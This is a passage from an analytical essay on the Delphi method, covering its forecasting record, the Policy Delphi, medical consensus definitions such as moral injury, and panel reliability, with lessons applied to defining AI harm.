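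If Delphi forecasts are more accurate than those from a discussion, that may only be because the discussion went badly. Comparing Delphi with a simple average, such as the median, is a harder test because taking the median already removes a lot of error. Suppose five panellists estimate how many hospitals a cyberattack would shut down, and answer 10, 20, 40, 100 and 400. If the true number is 50, the median of 40 is closer than any of the other answers. If the true number is 500, higher than anyone guessed, the median is still closer than the two lowest answers. As Dalkey noted, the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the group's answers, and usually closer than more than half when the truth lies within their range.

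A single questionnaire is enough to get the benefit of taking a median. A Delphi study also ends in a median, so its feedback and extra rounds are justified only if they improve on the first-round median. In Dalkey's experiments, that improvement was small.

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed other researchers' experiments and tallied which method performed better in each.

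| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averages of independent answers | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

Researchers have found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured group methods, so the gain in accuracy may come from having some structure rather than from anything specific to Delphi.

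Oddly, Delphi's record is slightly better against the stronger alternative. This may be because counting studies gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one. Researchers can also compare a panel's last round with its own first round, as Dalkey did, which makes a small gain easier to detect than comparing two different groups of people. The tally supports the claim that feedback tends to improve accuracy, but it doesn't show by how much.

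The evidence behind it is also limited. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, notes that there are few validation studies and that researchers often failed to describe the relevant conditions, which makes it hard to tell which parts of Delphi matter. Many laboratory studies also simplify the method in ways that could matter a good deal, such as by changing who sits on the panel and what feedback panelists get.

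In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted researchers to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps when using it informally to prompt ideas. Rowe and Wright's tallies are fair evidence against the charge that nobody had shown any benefit from Delphi, but we can learn little from them about whether a panel can see twenty years ahead, because laboratory experiments are too short to test such forecasts.

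### What RAND's panels expected of 1984 and 2000

The best early test of long-range Delphi forecasting is a RAND study whose forecasts can now be compared with six decades of events. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, and 82 completed at least one questionnaire. Just over half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel had four rounds about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people replied per round. For most events, the facilitators worked out the year by which each panellist thought the event had an even chance of happening, then reported the median and quartiles of those years.

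When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the interquartile range of the answers also narrowed, typically to about five-eighths of its original size. The automation panel converged least, with its ranges falling to 73% of their original size. Some of this narrowing may have had causes other than persuasion, since people joined and left the panels between rounds and the facilitators reworded many questions.

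One of the reworded questions was about machine intelligence. In the third round, the automation panel gave a median of 1995 for a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150, with an interquartile range of 1985 to 2025. For the last round, Gordon and Helmer explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the range shrank from 40 years to 16. A good part of the earlier disagreement was probably about what "comprehends" meant, though the panellists may also have changed their minds about computers.

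Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' answers into descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000. Under the fairly generous rule used below, a dated forecast counts as realised if the event happened, as worded, by the end of the panel's interquartile range (shown in brackets). A forecast without a range comes from one of the two descriptions and had to come true by the year described.

| Forecast | Panel's date | What happened | Verdict |
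|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 (1967–1970) | Intelsat, an international consortium, reached global coverage in 1969 | Realised |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | Gene therapy helped small numbers of patients from about 2000 | Realised, read narrowly |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion power station by 2000 | Not realised |
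| Machine scoring above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | None by 2000 | Not realised |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | None | Not realised |
| People landing on Mars | By 2000 | None | Not realised |
| World population | 4.3 billion in 1984, 5.1 billion in 2000 | About 4.8 billion and 6.1 billion | Too low |
| Wide, socially accepted use of drugs to change personality | 1983 (1980–2000) | Wide use of antidepressants by the 1990s | Depends on what counts |
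| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | Gradual improvement | Nothing to score against |

The population forecast is perhaps the most surprising failure, because population changes slowly and demographers had good data. The panel expected the population to grow by roughly two billion between 1963 and 2000, but the actual increase was about three billion. Gordon and Helmer noticed at the time that the panel's whole interquartile range lay below a simple extrapolation of past growth. The panellists had assumed that people would take up birth control, though they found this the hardest factor to predict.

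The space panel made the opposite mistake and expected too much. Its interquartile ranges for events in the next 15 years were remarkably narrow, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. Such agreement is little more reliable than the timetable itself. If everyone on a panel relies on the same government plan and the government drops it, they will all be wrong, and feedback within the panel would not have warned them.

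The automation panel predicted some developments too early and others too late. It expected household robots before newspapers that readers could print at home. By the end of the 1990s, anyone with a web connection and a printer could print a newspaper article, but robots were not yet cleaning people's homes. The panel also took unemployment from automation very seriously. One third of its members expected social upheaval, while the majority thought that countermeasures such as retraining would prevent severe disruption. Both views are hard to score because neither "upheaval" nor "severe" had a threshold.

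Gordon and Helmer conceded that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. On the weather item, for example, the science panel's answers were close enough by the second round for the facilitators to announce a consensus, "not within 5 but within 35 years". But the item didn't specify how many days ahead a reliable forecast should reach, or how often it could be wrong. A panel can evidently agree on when an event will happen without agreeing on what the event is. The item on personality drugs is also ambiguous, since a psychiatrist could reasonably deny that treating depression changes anyone's personality.

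The share of forecasts "realised" in any long-range survey needs careful reading because it depends on who judged them. Somebody had to decide whether gene therapy for a few rare diseases counted, and whether an event that came five years late was a hit or a miss. A lenient judge can raise the share substantially without the forecasts being any better. The fairest procedure is probably to write down the test for each item when the panel answers, and later have people who don't know the panel's forecasts decide whether events met it.

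A single outcome can't show whether a probability forecast was right. The war prevention panel gave a median probability of 20% for another major war within 25 years. None happened, but a 20% forecast implies an 80% chance of that. Researchers can instead test calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a panel is well calibrated, about twenty of every hundred events it puts at 20% should happen, and about half of the events in a study like Gordon and Helmer's should happen by their median dates. Testing this takes many forecasts, and world wars and, so far, AI catastrophes are too rare to provide enough of them.

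### Markets, tournaments and the 2022 AI forecasts

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, traders collectively think the event has roughly a 30% chance of happening. Traders who know better can make money by correcting the price, and they can stake more when they are more confident. A Delphi panel normally gives every expert equal weight and doesn't pay them for accuracy. Markets also need a written rule for settling each contract, so Gordon and Helmer would have had to say what they meant by reliable weather forecasts.

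Prediction markets are poorly suited to forecasting distant disasters. Few people will tie up money for thirty years, and a trader who correctly bets on the end of civilisation is unlikely to be paid. Market prices also don't reveal the reasons behind them, which a regulator would need when writing a definition of harm.

A forecasting tournament scores people on their predictions without requiring them to trade. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, also resembled Delphi in some ways. Its 169 participants made forecasts, argued and updated over four stages. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's predictions more accurate. Delphi panellists have no such incentive to help each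 other forecast accurately.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants, domain experts who worked in fields relevant to threats to humanity's survival and superforecasters who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's results post lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the post it wrote with Williams lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

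By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the subject experts and the skilled forecasters were about equally accurate overall.

The groups did differ on AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both underestimated its progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. AI systems scored much higher than participants had expected on three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects), and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). This is a reason not to replace the specialists on an AI panel with people who are good at forecasting in general.

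This isn't a very strong reason, though. A better language model will usually do better on all three tests, so the results are closer to one surprise than three. The experts' forecasts were also too low, but by less. A test score is at most evidence about a hazard, so people who in 2022 underestimated how good AI would become at mathematics may still have been right about the harm it would do by 2025.

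In the 1964 RAND study, the automation panel expected a high-scoring machine too soon, while both groups in 2022 expected high scores too late. A facilitator who had responded to the 1964 error by moving experts' dates for AI later would have made the 2022 forecasts worse, so there is no simple historical correction to apply to what a panel on AI says today. The institute also compared only two groups of people, so its results can't show whether exchanging arguments made either group more accurate than a single private questionnaire would have.

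### Scoring a definition

All of these scores depend on someone having decided what would count as the answer. Gordon and Helmer's IQ question could be scored once they had defined "comprehends", and anyone could then see in 1990 that no machine had met the test. Events in 1990 or later could show that the panel's forecast was wrong, but not whether scoring 150 on an IQ test was the right way to define intelligence in a machine.

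A definition of AI harm can't be checked against outcomes the way a forecast can. If a Delphi panel forecast how many people AI-enabled attacks on hospitals would seriously injure by 2030, somebody could count the injured in 2031 and score the panel. That count couldn't show whether California was right to set its threshold for a catastrophe at fifty people.

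## How have other fields used Delphi to make policy and agree on definitions?

Governments have used Delphi since the late 1960s for policy choices, which also have no known answer to check against. Murray Turoff, an analyst in the US Office of Emergency Preparedness, introduced a version called the Policy Delphi in 1969 and published it in 1970. It sets out the opposing positions on an issue and the reasons behind them. Medical researchers have instead mostly used Delphi to get specialists to agree on a single definition. One of their recent studies tried to define a kind of harm, so it is probably the closest precedent for a panel on AI.

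### Turoff's Policy Delphi

Turoff (1975) wrote in *The Policy Delphi* that a policy issue has "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". An economist can estimate what a rule would cost, but if the estimate settled the argument, the issue would no longer be one of policy. Turoff therefore wanted panellists who represented the different sides, even if that made consensus very unlikely. He suggested 10 to 50 panellists. A small committee could then write the policy using the options the panel had identified and the arguments for and against each.

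The panel states the issue, lists the options, takes initial positions, gives reasons for the disagreements, evaluates those reasons, and then reconsiders the options. Turoff thought this would ideally take five rounds. Most facilitators use three or four rounds by drafting the obvious options themselves and asking for reasons in the first round.

Panellists rate the options on two scales and the arguments on two others. Each scale has four levels.

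| Scale | Applies to | Top level | Bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Options | Very desirable: justified on its own merits | Very undesirable: extremely harmful |
| Feasibility | Options | Definitely feasible: no political or technical obstacle | Definitely unfeasible: unworkable |
| Importance | Arguments | Very important: must be resolved | Unimportant: should be dropped |
| Confidence | Arguments | Certain: low risk of being wrong | Unreliable: no use as a basis for a decision |

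Suppose a panel considers making AI companies report every intrusion by their systems, including those that damage nothing. A security engineer might think this very desirable but unfeasible, because companies would miss most of the intrusions. A company's lobbyist might think it feasible but undesirable. On a single scale of agreement, both might answer 2 out of 5, and the facilitator would conclude that they hold similar views. If they rated desirability and feasibility separately, the facilitator could see that the engineer might accept a narrower rule covering only the intrusions a company has confirmed, while the lobbyist probably wouldn't.

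Ratings of importance and confidence can differ in the same way. Turoff noted that a panellist may consider an argument false and still rate it important because other people believe it. A regulator would want to know about such an argument, since answering it could change votes.

None of the scales has a midpoint, because Turoff thought neutral answers contribute little to a policy debate. Panellists had to take a side or answer "no judgment".

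To find the items that divide a panel most, Turoff recommended a measure by J. B. Schneider, who had used the method for highway planning around Seattle. The facilitator calculates each subgroup's average rating, takes the absolute difference between every pair of subgroups, and adds up the differences:

polarisation = Σ |average of group i − average of group j|, over all pairs of groups

If lawyers, engineers and company staff give an option average desirability ratings of 3.5, 3 and 1.5, the differences between pairs of groups are 0.5, 2 and 1.5, which add up to 4. Ranking the options by this total shows which ones the groups disagree about most. The total doesn't measure disagreement within a group, such as among the lawyers.

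Two early exercises show how much the design matters. In San Mateo County, California, around 80 people from different parts of the community rated options for the county government on a seven-point scale of agreement. The exercise found consensus where it existed and produced some new options, but it had no step for exploring why people disagreed, which Turoff considered its one shortcoming. In 1970 the Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND ran a Delphi study on civil defence that asked panellists to choose sides on items worded as "should/should not" and to write the strongest arguments for each side. The panellists received about 70 items and wrote roughly eight times as much material in response. Having to condense that much material makes a Policy Delphi much more work than a forecasting study.

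Turoff also observed that people with strong views begin by assuming that their opponents haven't understood the problem, so they write a few short comments to clear up the confusion. They start to argue carefully only in the third round, when they see that the other side still disagrees and has arguments of its own. He thought this justified a fourth round. He had also seen panels begin in agreement and end in disagreement because the members discovered that the issue was harder than they had thought. A facilitator looking for consensus would count that as a failure. Turoff bases these observations on his experience of running and reading such studies, and he reports no controlled comparison.

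He also warned that dissenters tend to drop out when their views go unexplored, leaving an "artificial" consensus. A facilitator can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of participants who left with those of participants who stayed.

### What reached the eLAC plan

Latin American and Caribbean governments had a joint plan, eLAC2007, for using information technology in development. The United Nations' economic commission for the region, ECLAC, ran a Policy Delphi from April 2006 to September 2007 to find priorities for the plan's successor. Hilbert and Othmer, in *eLAC Policy Priorities Delphi*, report 1,454 contributions from the public, private and academic sectors and civil society. Three online questionnaires brought in 1,274 of them, and two face-to-face consultations the other 180. Anyone who took part in several of the five rounds was probably counted each time, which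 would make the number of participants smaller.

The organisers could not choose a panel as Turoff recommended, because the region had no established network of people working on the subject. They began instead with something closer to an open opinion poll. This lets in people the organisers would not have thought to invite, but it also means the balance of views depends on who takes part.

In February 2008, ministers meeting in San Salvador adopted the new plan, eLAC2010. ITeM and APC's *Análisis de participación e incidencia en el proceso eLAC* (2008) lists its six areas:

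- education and training
- access and infrastructure
- health
- public administration and e-government
- business and e-commerce
- policy instruments and strategies

Almost any set of priorities for information technology would fit under these headings, so they don't show how much the Delphi study influenced the plan. *Foresight tools for participative policy-making in inter-governmental processes in developing countries* (Hilbert, Miles and Othmer, 2009) describes the study's results as input to the governments' negotiation. To measure the study's influence, a researcher would have to trace each goal in the plan back to the ratings and list the highly rated proposals that governments left out.

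Hilbert, Miles and Othmer, who helped run the exercise they assessed, conclude that a Policy Delphi can make public decisions more transparent and accountable, and that governments acknowledged the value of the contributions. But when two civil society organisations, ITeM and APC, asked for the list of questionnaire respondents so that they could invite them to their own survey, they did not get it. Protecting respondents' identities would be a good reason to refuse, but without even a breakdown by sector and country, an outsider can't judge whose priorities the ratings represent.

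Civil society groups had also asked for a full seat on the body coordinating the plan, with the same powers as governments. Some governments did not support this, and the ministers offered an observer seat without settling what an observer could do. APC later took that seat, so it was not a neutral party, but its account fits what Turoff intended. A Policy Delphi informs decision-makers but gives the panel no share in the decision, and facilitators should tell participants this at the start.

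### Two medical conditions with new names

Specialists sometimes need a shared definition rather than a list of opposing positions. Doctors have to record one name for a patient's condition, and researchers need to know that two studies covered the same kind of patient.

The British psychologist Dorothy Bishop led CATALISE, a project on children who have serious trouble with language for no known medical reason. Specialists used several names for the condition, and many of them diagnosed it only if a child's language lagged well behind their nonverbal ability. CATALISE first ran a Delphi study on how to identify the children who need help, and then a second on what to call their condition. In the second study, 57 experts rated statements over two rounds, and 19 of the 21 reached at least 78% agreement. The panel chose the name "developmental language disorder" and dropped the requirement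 for a gap between language and nonverbal ability.

Dropping that requirement was partly a factual matter, because researchers can test whether children with and without the gap respond differently to therapy. It was also a decision about who should be eligible for help. Many clinicians and researchers have adopted the new name, but some, particularly in the United States, still study the narrower group under the older name "specific language impairment".

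Liver specialists used a similar process to rename "non-alcoholic fatty liver disease", which became "metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease" (MASLD) in 2023. A panel of 236 members from 56 countries answered four rounds of questionnaires, and consensus required a 67% majority. The old definition mostly described what the disease was not, while the new one requires at least one metabolic risk factor, such as obesity or high blood pressure.

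In that study, 74% of respondents thought the old terminology flawed enough to consider changing it. But only 61% considered the word "non-alcoholic" stigmatising, and 66% said the same of "fatty", so neither view reached 67%. The panel could agree to look for a new name without agreeing on whether the old one stigmatised patients, because some members had scientific reasons for wanting a change. Major liver societies in Europe and the Americas adopted MASLD, but some specialists still prefer MAFLD, which a different group of experts proposed in 2020.

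### How open answers became 63 statements about moral injury

Moral injury is the lasting psychological, social and spiritual damage that can follow an event which deeply violates a person's moral beliefs. Soldiers may develop it after killing, and nurses after watching patients suffer because there were too few resources to treat them. Researchers call such events "potentially morally injurious". In the terms used here for AI, the event is a hazard and the injury is a harm. Critics have faulted questionnaires on moral injury for asking about the event and its effects in the same item.

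An earlier review had found 12 definitions of moral injury in the military, only two of them based on empirical research. In *An expert-driven consensus framework for the study of potentially morally injurious events*, Houle, Birch and colleagues (2026) used a three-round online Delphi study to define these events and their effects. They invited 57 experts, 41 of whom they knew personally or through professional contacts. Twenty-nine answered the first round, 20 the second and 19 the third. The panel included psychologists, psychiatrists, chaplains and a few people with experience of the events, but most members were academics or researchers, and most came from Western countries.

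In the first round, panellists wrote free answers to open questions. Two of the researchers developed a set of codes for recurring themes, independently applied them to every anonymised answer, and met regularly to compare their coding. They used the results to write 58 statements, which the panel rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) in the second round. Under a rule set in advance, a statement reached consensus if at least 80% of panellists rated it above the midpoint.

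For the third round, the researchers summarised the panel's comments, rewrote statements that had failed, and showed each new version beside the old one, with the old version's median and interquartile range. They merged four statements into two, removed one as outside the study's scope, and added others based on panellists' comments. This left 63 statements, counting those that had already passed. Nine people who had helped supply material for the statements never rated them, and Houle and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the disagreement.

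| Theme | Statements | Accepted | A statement that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people are exposed | 4 | 4 | None |
| Transgressive acts | 16 | 15 | The act is always interpersonal (74%) |
| Consequences | 8 | 6 | They include biological dysfunction (41%) |
| Comparison with trauma | 7 | 5 | These events are the extreme end of a spectrum (78%) |
| Who is responsible | 5 | 3 | The person affected must blame someone (74%) |
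| Betrayal | 12 | 0 | Betrayal is objective (50%) |
| Subjectivity | 2 | 0 | The person's own judgment decides whether an act is a transgression (74%) |
| High stakes | 9 | 0 | The situation must be high-stakes (63%) |

Houle and colleagues report consensus on 55% of the statements. The panel accepted 33 of them, and the percentage apparently also includes two on betrayal that more than 80% of panellists rejected. That figure depends heavily on how the researchers divided the material into statements. Every panellist agreed with three separate statements on exposure, one each for a single event, similar events over time, and an accumulation of different events. If the researchers had combined the nine statements on high stakes into one, and it had failed, the figure would have risen to 64% without anyone changing their mind. Readers of a Delphi report should therefore look at which statements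 passed and give little weight to the proportion.

### What the moral injury panel could agree to say

Some statements passed because the researchers made them more precise. In the second round, panellists did not reach consensus on whether an event has to cause harm to be potentially morally injurious. Several asked what "harm" meant, and one gave the example of a drunk driver who almost hits a child. The version that passed in the third round, with 83% agreement, separates the hazard from the harm by specifying that "actual harm" need not result.

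Asking panellists to define a term didn't help when they had no clear idea of what it meant. In Houle and colleagues' study, panellists mentioned "biological dysfunction" in the first round and then complained that the term was vague. The researchers invited them to define it, and nobody did. Only 41% agreed that it was a consequence of these events, and the researchers were right to leave it out.

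Other statements passed because they ruled out very little. The panel readily agreed that a transgression can be an act or an omission, deliberate or unintentional, and that a person can commit it, witness it or suffer it. It also agreed that the consequences "can, at times," take the form of mental disorders. Statements that set a necessary condition did much worse. Of the seven that specify what an event or act must involve, using words such as "must", "always" or "necessary", only two passed. One requires the event to be morally transgressive, and the other requires somebody to judge that a moral transgression has occurred.

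A definition that mostly lists what can count doesn't set a clear minimum severity. Under the framework that Houle and colleagues built from the accepted statements, a white lie might qualify, since it is a deliberate act that violates trust. The panel rejected two statements that would have helped to exclude white lies. The first placed these events at the extreme end of a spectrum, with white lies as an example of the ordinary end, and failed by a single vote. The second required high stakes and failed by a wider margin. Panellists objected that extremity is subjective and that a strict definition of high stakes might exclude events that deserve recognition. Houle and colleagues list severity among the matters still open. A panel on AI harm could likewise agree on a long list of harms without agreeing on a severity scale.

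Panellists also sorted possible effects by whether they were central to the definition. Everyone who sorted "moral pain" called it central, and 84% said the same of guilt and of shame. Only 13% considered suicidal thoughts central, although earlier research had linked these events to suicidality. This is probably because the panel was looking for what distinguishes moral injury from other conditions, and suicidal thoughts occur in many of those. An effect can be very serious without being part of the definition, so a facilitator should ask separately what a harm is and how bad it can get.

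### Agreement that covered a dispute over values

The panel disagreed most seriously about who decides that something wrong has happened. Ninety per cent agreed that these events differ from traumatic ones because somebody must judge them to be a moral transgression, but only 74% agreed that the judgment of the person involved is what counts. One panellist asked whose appraisal should count, and argued that sexual assault is a transgression even if the victim denies that it was one. Others pointed out that communities shape moral standards.

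The framework includes judgment but does not specify whose judgment counts. Two researchers could follow it and count different events, one by asking the people affected and the other by applying a professional code. More evidence about symptoms would not show which of them was right, because they disagree about who has the moral authority to judge. A panel on AI harm would face the same problem if it asked whether a biased hiring system harms applicants who never find out about it and would not have objected.

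Betrayal caused a similar difficulty. Ninety per cent of the panel agreed that transgressive acts include betrayal, and large majorities rejected leaving it out of the definitions. Yet the panel could not agree on whether betrayal is an event or a reaction to one. Half agreed that it is objective and 78% that it is subjective, so some must have agreed with both. The framework includes the word "betrayal", but each panellist can read it in their own way. Houle and colleagues list the meaning of betrayal as the first of their unresolved debates.

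Some of the statements on betrayal failed because of how answers were counted, rather than because of disputes over values. Five statements were about who could be the "trusted party" that betrays someone, and three panellists marked each of them "not applicable". The researchers kept these answers in the total, so 14 agreements out of 18 came to 78% and fell short. Without them, the figure would have been 14 out of 15, or 93%, and four of the five statements would have passed. The three panellists may have rejected the preceding statement, that betrayal necessarily involves a trusted party.

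After the third round, Houle and colleagues concluded that further rounds were unlikely to produce agreement on the remaining statements, so they stopped and published the panel's objections alongside the votes. This makes their study more useful than many that report fuller agreement, because anyone who wants to use the framework can see which parts still need a decision.

The framework is a proposal. Veterans Affairs Canada's summary of the study presents it as a guide for future research and for helping health providers and others identify moral injury, but Houle works for the department, so its assessment is not independent. An earlier three-round Delphi study, *Defining and identifying potentially morally injurious experiences for secure mental healthcare workers* (Webb, Ireland and Lewis, 2025), had defined such events for staff in secure psychiatric care. Houle and colleagues considered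 its results too broad to give researchers the clear definition they need, a criticism that partly applies to their own framework.

Researchers have not clearly settled on the new wording either. In *Evaluating the association between potentially morally injurious events (PMIEs)*, Kakouris, Murphy and colleagues (2026) reviewed the link between these events and psychological distress. Two members of the review team had also worked on the Delphi study. The review defines the events as wrongs a person commits, wrongs a person witnesses or fails to prevent, and betrayal "by a trusted person", but only 68% of the Delphi panel had agreed that betrayal necessarily involves a trusted party.

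## Would another panel reach the same answer?

A Delphi panel's agreement is worth less if the same people would answer differently three months later, or if a second panel with the same qualifications would disagree with the first. Both are problems of reliability, which means getting the same result when somebody repeats the procedure. It also matters why the panellists moved closer together, since they may have learned from one another or simply given way to the majority. Their answers also need validity, which means they are about what the facilitator meant to ask about. A study can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, two panels could easily produce matching results because they misread an ambiguous question in the same way.

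### Asking the same people again

Facilitators rarely find out whether a panel would repeat its answer. They check whether ratings are stable between rounds, but this doesn't show it, because panellists have just seen the group's median and often their own previous rating, which they can copy. A proper test would be to send the final questionnaire again some months later, without feedback.

The little evidence available is discouraging. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) cites two studies in which panellists tended to converge less when more time passed between rounds. If an argument had persuaded them, a longer gap shouldn't have made much difference, so part of the convergence may have depended on having recently seen the group's numbers.

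Dalkey tried an easier test called split-half reliability, which divides one set of results in two and correlates the halves. According to Sackman, Dalkey's coefficients were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Sackman considered this marginal for a useful questionnaire. He also objected that Dalkey had measured reliability after the panellists received feedback, when their answers were no longer independent.

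Low reliability limits how accurate a panel's results can be, however good its members are. Sackman slightly overstated this limit when he argued that a test can't correlate more strongly with the truth than it does with itself. In standard test theory the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.5 still allows a correlation with the truth of up to about 0.7.

In a repeat test on AI harm, a panellist might have good reason to change a rating of AI-enabled hacking after six months, because AI systems change so quickly. A statement such as "unauthorised access counts as harm even if nothing is damaged" would make a better test, because new capabilities shouldn't affect its ratings much.

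### Three panels for each operation

The best evidence on whether a second panel would match the first comes from medicine. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method on coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. For each procedure they set up three panels of nine experts, chosen by stratified random sampling from specialist societies' nominations.

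The three panels separately rated the same clinical scenarios, weighing the procedure's risks against its benefits. Shekelle and colleagues used the final ratings to classify the procedure in each scenario as inappropriate or not, which lets researchers detect overuse. For coronary revascularisation, they also classified it as necessary or not, which lets researchers detect underuse.

| Classification | Agreement among the panels | Three-way kappa |
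|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation is inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularisation is necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

The classification with the highest agreement has one of the lowest kappas. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

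It is 1 when the panels agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Suppose two panels each sort 200 AI incidents into "severe" and "not severe". Both call the same 6 incidents severe and the same 184 not severe, and each panel calls 5 incidents severe that the other doesn't. They agree on 190 incidents, or 95%. But each panel labels only 11 incidents severe, or 5.5%. Two panels that assigned the label at random at that rate would agree about 89.6% of the time, mostly on incidents that neither called severe. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.52.

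For anyone who cares mainly about severe incidents, the relevant figure is that the panels agreed on only 6 of the 16 incidents that at least one of them called severe. Something similar probably happened with coronary revascularisation, since we would expect its high rate of agreement and middling kappa if the panels found few scenarios inappropriate.

Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, so one panel could find about twice as much overuse as another. The proportion classified as necessary varied by only 20%. The researchers called the method "far from perfect" and concluded that it may be useful for comparing populations, but that doctors should not use it on its own to direct the care of individual patients.

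Agreement on scenarios can also be a poor guide to agreement on real cases. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, three panels scored 2,894 scenarios, but 259 of those were enough to classify all 1,020 operations in the sample. If panels agree on thousands of rare scenarios but disagree on a few common ones, they will agree on a larger share of scenarios than of real cases. Researchers who compare two panels on AI harm should therefore have them classify a sample of recorded incidents as well as imagined ones.

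Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) were more positive in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*. Shekelle co-wrote that review too. The two verdicts are compatible if "acceptable" means good enough for comparing how often hospitals overuse an operation.

The 1998 figures are probably close to the highest agreement a replication can reach. Each set of three panels used the same scenarios and procedure and drew its members from the same lists. If another research team had written its own scenarios and recruited its own experts, the results would presumably have differed more. Kappa also corrects only for agreement by chance, not for agreement that comes from a shared blind spot.

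There is less replication evidence for forecasting panels. Sackman describes a 1969 study by McLoughlin in which two groups of experts independently answered the same 55 questions. For events they expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' median dates had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Martino, who wrote about technological forecasting, called this highly consistent. Sackman replied that the "true" median could then be up to seven years on either side of the forecast, which is not very good for events due within twenty years.

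A second panel's median might differ from the first panel's by up to about seven years. Sackman used that figure as the margin of error for a single panel, which overstates the error because the difference between two medians includes the errors of both. If the panels were equally noisy and neither tended to give earlier dates than the other, each would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 years (3.54 divided by the square root of 2) and a margin of error of about five years.

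### When students give the same answers as experts

In some studies, non-experts have given much the same answers as experts, which suggests that expertise may have had little effect on the results. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who helped develop Delphi, asked 58 senior scientists and science administrators how technological change would affect American values. OBrien reports that Welty later put the same questions to 192 engineering students, and then to 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences from the experts. Bedford, who ran a Delphi study for Bell Canada on communications services in the home, compared 26 specialists with 25 housewives and found remarkably few differences.

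O'Brien and Sackman took such results as evidence that expertise matters much less than Delphi's inventors had claimed. On this view, a second panel may match the first because both share their society's assumptions, rather than because both know the subject.

This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Failing to find a significant difference between two small groups doesn't show that they are the same. Specialists also may not know much more than other people about the topics in question, since a housewife in 1972 probably had as good an idea of what people wanted at home as a sociologist did. When Nutt used a different group method to compare groups planning health services, the experts' plans were of considerably higher quality than the consumers'. The consumers' plans were more innovative, but the experts found them unacceptable.

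A Delphi study of AI harm would benefit from giving the same questionnaire to a panel of laypeople. If they agree with the experts that losing a job to AI counts as harm, the definition doesn't need to rest on the experts' authority. If the two panels disagree about whether an attack on one hospital would spread to others, the experts probably know something that the laypeople don't.

Who is on the panel can matter more than how well it agrees. Sackman reproduces a colleague's memo, based on a *New Yorker* article, about a study that the consulting firm Arthur D. Little undertook for the US government in the early 1970s. The study used Delphi to set a safety limit for asbestos in workplace air, with options from 2 to 30 fibres per cubic centimetre. According to the article, Irving Selikoff was the only member of the health panel who had neither been a paid consultant for the asbestos industry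 nor received its support for his research. Selikoff asked why anyone should guess at the effects of asbestos when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown them.

A second panel that the firm recruited the same way would very likely have agreed with the first, so replication would not have exposed the problem. The facilitator has to address it earlier, when choosing the panel. Drawing names at random from a broad list, as Shekelle's team did, stops the facilitator from picking friends and allies, though it can't correct a one-sided list. Facilitators can also report results by subgroup. Derian and Morize did this in a study of artificial hearts and found that experts with similar views clustered together, which a single median for the whole panel would have hidden.

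### Did the panellists learn something or give in?

Panelists' opinions nearly always move closer together, as they did in RAND's experiments. This can happen because panelists learn or because they give in, and a narrower spread is not enough to determine which.

Cyphert and Gant, and later Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, tested this by giving panellists false information about how the group had answered. OBrien, who cites three experiments with fictitious first-round results, reports that the average second-round answer moved toward the false figure, but he gives no numbers for how far. He concludes that Delphi can guide opinion as well as collect it.

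These experiments show that a panel can converge even when it has received no true information about the group's views. They do not prove that the panellists caved in to pressure. The panellists had no reason to suspect a trick, and someone who believes that twenty competent colleagues put the answer at 50 can reasonably treat that as evidence and revise an estimate of 5,000. The experiments also show how much depends on the facilitator, because an honest mistake in a spreadsheet could move a panel in the same way as a deliberate lie. Having a second person check each summary against the raw answers before it goes out takes little effort and helps protect against this.

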